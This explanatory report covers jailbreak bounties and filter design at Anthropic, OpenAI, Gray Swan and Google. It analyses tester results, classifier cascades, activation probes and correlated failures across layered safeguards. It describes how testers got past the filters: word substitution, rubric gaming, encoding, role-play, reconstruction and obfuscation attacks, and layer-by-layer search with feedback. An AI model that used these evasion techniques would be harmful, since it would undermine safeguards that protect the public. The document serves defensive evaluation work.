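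None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester had answers to more than six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak depended on the software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

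Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted each block in which a tester sent a query. They chose the length of the blocks to match the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey, so the total is too high if those testers exaggerated. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is the bottom of the interval. The central estimate works out to about 26 hours per active tester. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly $3,000 of it for answering the survey, so testers earned an average of about $20 an hour for the attacks.

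Because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, some of its strength may have come from blocking nearly everything close to the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues later trained improved classifiers on the same constitution, with a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the new classifiers blocked more than the prototype had. But the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new classifiers.

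### How testers exploited the grading

Anthropic graded the testers' answers with rubrics, as it did in the automated test of its improved filters. To pass, a tester had to score at least half the average of the helpful-only answers, compared with about a quarter in the automated test. The rubric for one question, about a plant toxin, listed 12 points that an answer might cover. Helpful-only answers averaged 9.2, so a tester needed five to pass.

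The most successful testers mainly exploited this scoring system. They replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vague or harmless ones, which got the question past the input classifier. They also asked for long, technical answers, which were likely to mention many of the listed points by chance. One answer to the toxin question scored 8 out of 12 although neither the answer nor the prompt mentioned the toxin or the plant. The answer described general laboratory methods, which overlap with those in the rubric.

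Sharma and colleagues read many of these answers and judged them much less useful than a helpful-only model's. Their judgment is plausible for a novice, who wouldn't know which of the general methods apply or what is missing. It is less clear that it holds for someone with laboratory training, although they also need less help.

None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that state the harmful request openly, though these work on models without classifiers. This is probably the programme's best evidence that the filters changed what attackers had to do.

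Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The results for individual questions partly support him, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail and only four answered the hardest. An attacker who needed answers only to the easier questions would face a much weaker defence than the overall result suggests.

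### How much partial answers would help

The earlier calculation of an attacker's chances over a long project counted only detailed answers, which the attacker got 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' full model also gives the attacker some chance of completing a step with an incomplete answer. It assumes that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, 50% of the time with half as much, and 5% of the time with less than that. The attacker gets half detail for the remaining 40% of steps, so the chance of completing one step is:

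0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.77 with the guarded model and 0.95 with the unguarded one. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing all N steps are 0.77^N and 0.95^N.

The last column of this table replaces the independence assumption with a 60% chance that the attacker finds one jailbreak that gives full detail at every step. Otherwise, the attacker gets half detail at every step.

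| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded, independent steps | Guarded, one jailbreak decides every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 36% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

With 50 independent steps, the classifiers reduce the attacker's chance of success about 36,000-fold. The paper reports a median reduction of 100,000-fold from its simulations. If one jailbreak either works on every step or fails on every step, the reduction is about 1.7-fold. The attacker's chance of getting a detailed answer to any single question is 60% in both cases.

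In the model, one failed step also ends the project. Sharma and colleagues point out that a novice could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions. If the attacker could retry each failed step once, with the same independent odds of success, the reduction over 50 steps would fall from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The 60% comes from the best of more than a hundred testers, who had feedback that a real attacker would lack, and some of the answers behind it probably scored too high. But the size of the reduction depends so heavily on the assumptions about independence and retries that the figure of 100,000 is a poor guide to real projects.

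### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

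| | HackerOne programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339 who passed the first level |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | One retry per report, for most of the programme | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |
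| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal, because it worked on the last question only when the prompt contained parts of the answer, and some other questions needed substantial changes to the prompt. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The most successful approaches included encoding the text, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection.

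In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that success took each of the four entrants at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Even with answers to seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A novice who obtained one of these jailbreaks might therefore have to adapt it to each new question. Without a grader, the novice could check an answer only by trying it in a laboratory.

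Anthropic also found that the jailbroken answers were less detailed than a helpful-only model's, scoring about 69% as much on average across the eight questions. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed a level, so these scores mostly reflect where people stopped. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones (4.8 points to 4.4). The result is weak evidence that jailbreaks make a model less capable.

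The grader was a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, so grading errors probably had little effect on who won.

Anthropic's 2026 summary of this work mentions one universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program", which evidently refers to the demonstration. Feedback is the most likely reason that the demonstration produced one and the earlier programme did not. A participant who can learn from 40 graded attempts at one question has a large advantage over someone who gets a single retry. The filters and questions also differed, and luck may have played a part. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none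 in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

Neither result applies directly to a commercial service. The classifiers that Anthropic planned to deploy in May 2025 were smaller than those in the demonstration and meant to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be easier to break. But Anthropic left the demonstration's filters unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters and patch the weaknesses they found.

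### Anthropic's later bounties

In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects. Participants attacked unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Opus 4.

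Anthropic published only a general account of what the testers found. Its safeguards report says the bounty and other testing revealed "several jailbreaking methods" that could extract information on the forbidden subject. Most of these methods produced badly degraded answers, though some produced better ones, and Anthropic had fixes for all of them. The report does not separate the bounty's findings from those of other testing or give the hours testers spent, so it can't be used to compare the bounty with the February demonstration.

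Anthropic also tested new filters on attacks from the first HackerOne programme, using those that had drawn answers at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. The prototype blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the filters planned for release in May 2025 blocked 98.3%. Developers can use such a test to check that an update hasn't reopened old gaps, but not to find new ones.

The programme is now permanent, and accepted participants can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They may tell others that they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even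 one that Anthropic has fixed.

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it added a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for review. It did not announce reward amounts. Anthropic also reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but said that full robustness is probably impossible. The public had by then had only about three days with Fable 5, from its release on 9 June until Anthropic suspended access on 12 June. Expert testers had longer, but the lack of a universal jailbreak so early on is still weak evidence of robustness.

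### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, the company instead runs private campaigns on particular harms. It announced three for biology in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026):

| Model | Start of testing | Questions | Prize for one universal prompt | Prize for using several prompts |
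|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Possible smaller awards |

To win OpenAI's top prize, a tester has to find one prompt that gets answers to every question from a new chat. From GPT-5 onwards, the prompt must also not trigger OpenAI's moderation. These rules are stricter than Anthropic's because a method that works on every question after small changes to the wording would not win, even though it could be just as useful to an attacker. An unclaimed prize would therefore not rule out such a method.

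The GPT-5.5 bounty may also have covered only one product. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) lists only the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, as in scope. The bounty's results might not apply to the same model in ChatGPT, where the surrounding safeguards could differ.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the top reward to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prize. The increase could mean that nobody had succeeded, that too few skilled people had applied, or that OpenAI now values such discoveries more.

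Participants in all three campaigns signed agreements covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI, so a participant who won or came close could not publish the details independently. The announcements do not report the outcomes.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public platform called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participants in the first contest, in September 2024, broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants usually broke them within about a day. This account comes from Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, who also believes developers have since made their models much more robust.

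Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Contestants use prompt injection to try to take control of AI agents, so the contest tests how well agents resist outsiders' instructions. It will provide little direct evidence about filters that stop the user from getting help with weapons. Contestants may use their own AI agents, but a person must direct each one, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour.

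Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. So if a newer system survives longer, its safeguards may have improved, or fewer capable people may have tried to break it.

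### Why "none found" does not mean "none exists"

Anthropic found no universal jailbreak in the first five days of its February demonstration, but the same filters failed within the next two.

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/T. Participants in the HackerOne programme found none in 4,720 hours, which is evidence against a rate higher than one per 1,570 hours but is compatible with any lower rate. A hundred people working ten hours a week would put in 1,570 hours in less than two weeks.

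The calculation weights all hours equally, which is probably wrong. Everyone who passed the February demonstration worked for at least 33 hours, more than the average active tester spent in the HackerOne programme. A few people who work for weeks may test a system harder than hundreds who each try for an afternoon, even if the total hours are the same.

The reward also affects who takes part and what they report. Anthropic calculates that its top payment of $26,000 in 2025 was worth $520 an hour to someone who needed 50 hours to find a jailbreak. But only successful testers earn that much, so skilled people who doubt they will succeed may prefer paid work. Testers who could sell a jailbreak for more on the black market also have a reason not to report it. Anthropic lists this as a way its bounty could fail, and might raise its rewards in response.

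A bounty can test a filter harder than ordinary misuse would, because participants get feedback and access. Anthropic told its first testers how the system worked, and its graders told them which answers were good enough. A novice attacker would have neither advantage, and repeated attempts could get their account banned. A result of zero is therefore stronger evidence that the filter would stop novices than that it would stop a well-funded group with months to work and experts to check the answers.

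Developers have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but they could safely publish the number of testers, the hours spent, the feedback given and the number of successes. Anthropic published these figures for its first programme and the February demonstration, so outsiders can estimate a discovery rate, which is also useful for comparing Anthropic's 2026 designs. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether a bounty with no reported winner tested the filter thoroughly or attracted only a few brief attempts.

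## Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes, January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesign of its constitutional classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new version judges the prompt and response together instead of separately. It also gets much of its information from the guarded model's activations, so it takes far less compute to run.

### What separate filters missed

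Further testing of the older design revealed two kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text and has the model reassemble them, so the input classifier does not detect the request. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer. A filter can recognise some disguises from the answer alone, but others make sense only alongside the prompt, which the older output classifier never received, so it could not interpret them.

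Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as the share of a model's normal usefulness that it loses after a jailbreak. By that measure, Opus 4 lost about 34% and 56% under the two attacks. The variation worried Anthropic's researchers, because attackers could probably find other methods that reduce usefulness less.

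Later evidence supports that worry. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five biology benchmarks. The more capable models lost less performance, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly every attack. The benchmarks were harmless, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But the paper cites another attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that gets past deployed safeguards without a meaningful loss of ability. It advises developers not to assume that a jailbreak makes a model less useful without testing that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

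### Reading the prompt and response together

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then checks the response in batches, in the context of the prompt, while the main model writes it. The classifier reuses its calculations for earlier text, which limits the compute these repeated checks need.

Anthropic used its existing input classifier to check the whole exchange. The classifier needed no special training for this because, when a model reassembles a scattered request, the result often resembles the ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters because it ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the response as well as the prompt, whereas the older output classifier was a smaller model.

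Paid testers tried to get both systems to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older system in 695,000 queries and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

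### The cost of a cascade

To save computation, Anthropic next put two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second classifiers, and f is the share of traffic that the first one escalates. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 100, the total is 33 + 0.10 × 100 = 43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The table also shows what happens with other values:

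| First stage | c₁ | Share escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Small classifier | 33 | 10% | 43 |
| Small classifier | 33 | 5.5% | 39 |
| Detector that costs almost nothing | about 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Detector that costs almost nothing | about 0 | 5.5% | 5.5 |

In a cascade, most of the compute goes to the first stage, because it checks every exchange. Halving the escalated traffic would save little, but a first stage that used almost no compute would save a lot.

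Anthropic reports that its cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Using a cascade accounts for a factor of only about 2.3, according to the formula. The rest came from newer models and faster software.

A cascade has a weakness that a single classifier lacks. If an attacker disguises an exchange so that the first stage rates it as harmless, the second stage never checks it. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks it had collected. This was practical because the second stage lets most escalated exchanges through.

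### Linear probes

A linear probe can serve as the first stage and adds almost no computation, because it computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced.

Anthropic had tried this in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors to identify requests for help with biological weapons. The simplest averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. If 20 tokens in a 20,000-token prompt are dangerous, they make up only 0.1% of the average.

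A second probe scored each token, kept a moving average of the scores that gave the newest token half the weight, and used the average's highest value. In the example, 20 dangerous tokens in a row would push this average almost to its maximum, however long the prompt was. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better, matching a classifier that needed about 25% of that computation.

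Cunningham and colleagues tested these detectors on about 4,000 harmful prompts generated from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions and about 2,500 that people had written to attack other systems. They did not test attacks on the detectors themselves, and warned that a probe might do worse under direct attack, partly because it depends on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Anthropic argued the opposite in its 2026 announcement, saying that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. Neither publication tests either claim directly.

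The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers responses as well as prompts and uses activations from every layer of the model. Its score at token t is:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at that token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The score is a logit, which is positive if the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not. A function called the sigmoid converts it to a probability, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

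During training, the researchers averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Moderate smoothing helped, but much larger windows made the probe worse. In use, the probe keeps a moving average, so it stores only one number between tokens.

The researchers also changed the training loss, to avoid penalising the probe for low scores on the harmless opening of a response that later becomes harmful. The new loss gives more weight to tokens with high scores:

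L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The sums over t and s both run over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. As before, y is the label and BCE is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose the smoothed scores at four points in a response are −3, −3, 2 and −3. The loss depends on whether the response really is harmful:

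| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

With the new weights, the probe receives almost no penalty for low scores on the harmless parts of a harmful response, as long as it gives a high score somewhere. But one high score in a harmless response still leads to a large penalty, as it did with the running maximum that Anthropic used to train its earlier output classifier. The new method worked better for the probe.

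The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used for training. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as its Haiku 4.5 classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

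The probe needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

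z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a probe score that moderately indicates a harmful one. In tests, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than either alone, partly because they made different errors. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

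### Comparing the four systems

The table gives compute use relative to the older pair of filters. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, with a 95% interval that assumes testers find them independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | Refusals in production | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries |
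|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

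The final system uses much less compute than the cascade, 3.5 compared with 27.8. The cascade's second stage accounted for 23% of its total, or about 6.4, while checking 10% of traffic. Checking 5.5% would take about 3.5, which matches the final system's figure because the probe adds almost nothing.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Testers found less than a third as many vulnerabilities per query in the final system as in the oldest, but the intervals for the two rates overlap between 10 and 28 vulnerabilities per million queries. If the two systems were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would be in the final system. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest one, testers would find eight or fewer about 4% of the time. This is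 moderate evidence that judging prompts and responses together helps, but weak evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

Real discoveries are probably not independent, since a tester who finds one weakness may find several related ones. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals suggest.

The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and marking schemes for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, with bonuses for more detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material probably made the newer systems easier to attack, but the lower rewards may have discouraged testers from reporting partial successes. The models being guarded changed too, but the researchers doubt that this much affected their comparison of the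 first two systems, because in earlier work robustness had depended mostly on the classifiers.

No tester in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on either of the last two systems. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system, after an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries. Testers found four in 695,000 queries to the oldest system, and even at that rate, 198,000 queries would turn up none about a third of the time.

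The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company calculates an 87% drop by comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point increase in refusals it reported in 2025. But the older pair of filters in the 2026 comparison refused 0.073% of production traffic, so replacing them reduced refusals by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade. These rates come from different periods and models, and some of the blocked requests may have been harmful.

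### Very long prompts

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Their probes screen for prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and read activations from one layer in the middle of the model.

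To make long test prompts, the researchers put short requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
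| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a filter | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it can still dilute the signal over a long prompt. Using the highest token score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each token had an independent one-in-10-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would be flagged 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time.

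The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times more expensive. A design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system in which a language model repeatedly improves a program, had a similar overall error.

Google's comparison may be unfair to Anthropic's moving-average method. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their training setup suited larger probes and that their linear probes did much worse than a standard method on other data. They also didn't test a probe that uses every layer, as Anthropic's does.

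Whether a probe has a lower overall error than a language model depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When the researchers weighted a missed attack at a tenth of a false alarm on ordinary traffic, the rolling probe's error was 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%. With a weight of one-fiftieth, which they had tried earlier, the probe's error was 0.88% and Gemini's was 1.32%.

Google also tested a cascade. Its probe can pass a prompt, block it, or send it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is intermediate, whereas Anthropic's probe can only escalate an exchange. Escalating about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. By the cascade formula, escalating 8% of prompts would cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, so the one-fiftieth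 figure presumably refers to a setting that escalates only about 2%.

These probes offer much less protection against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attack requests as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. A detector that needs little compute can still stop many undisguised requests there.

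### Probes on larger models

A probe may improve when the model it monitors does. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained Anthropic's all-layer probe and a simpler one on 20 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The simpler probe used one layer at the last token of the prompt. They measured error as 1 minus the area under the ROC curve, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a million training labels, the error followed a power law:

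E = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α depend on the model family and the task. For the Qwen2.5 models on a test of true and false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. In other families, the reduction ranged from 7% to 24%. The law also held on five other tasks, including detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks.

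Larger models also needed fewer labels. On the true-or-false test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the largest needed about 240. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simpler probe did better than the all-layer probe only with fewer than about 9,100 labels. A developer responding to a new kind of misuse might therefore start with the simpler probe and switch to the all-layer probe after collecting more labels.

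Wu and Wei's measure averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that would block far too many harmless requests. Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and a probe with a good average score could still miss many attacks at that refusal rate.

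## Whether layers of safeguards fail independently

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine refusal training, classifiers and account reviews so that an attacker has to get past all of them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes line up. A second safeguard therefore adds protection only if it stops some attacks that the first one misses.

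### Multiplying miss rates

If safeguards fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented figures, in which a model refuses 60% of attacks of some kind, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets past all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

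By the same rule, two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 0.25%, or one in 400. The rule assumes that a request that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If it is more likely, the formula needs another term:

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters always miss the same requests. If both miss rates are 5% and ρ is 0.5, the probability that both filters miss a request is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%.

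| Correlation | Both filters miss | Second filter's miss rate on what the first missed | Reduction from adding the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | none |

Misses can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose nine-tenths of harmful requests are plain, and each of two filters misses 1% of them. The other tenth are well disguised, and each filter misses 41% of those. Each filter then misses 5% of harmful requests overall. If the filters are independent within each group, both miss about 1.7% of harmful requests, nearly seven times the 0.25% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only well-disguised requests gets past both filters 17% of the time.

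Miss rates multiply only if each filter can block a request by itself. In a cascade, an attacker has to fool only one of the two filters. If each filter independently missed 5% of harmful requests, the cascade would miss 9.75%, though a very low threshold on the first filter avoids most of the additional misses.

### Attackers who search

Miss rates are measured on a fixed set of requests, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. Suppose two independent layers each miss one attack in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million tries on average. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, they need about 1,000 tries to get past the first layer and another 1,000 to get past the second.

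| Layers | Average tries, blind search | Average tries, with feedback from each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |

If attackers can tell which layer blocked a prompt, the total number of attempts they need is roughly the sum of the attempts needed for each layer, not the product. This holds only if they can keep what worked against one layer while changing the rest of the prompt. The search takes longer if changes that get past the second layer tend to undo what got past the first.

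The people who tested Anthropic's January 2026 system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, 2,000 queries would take about 18 hours, and a million would take a year of continuous work. Automated tools can be much faster, but they also make the attack easier to notice.

Shared weaknesses between the layers also make the search much easier for an attacker who gets no feedback. If half of the candidates that get past the first layer also get past the second, the attacker needs only about 2,000 tries.

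Attacks can defeat whole layered systems. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that got past a system of filters on 71% of clearly harmful requests, where an earlier attack had succeeded on none. It succeeded on 33% without any access to the target system. The UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking (2026) also got past safeguards on deployed models.

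### Independent programmers and shared mistakes

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. In this method, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on a million random tests.

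The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of these failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four of the student programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. The students also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the pattern, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities.

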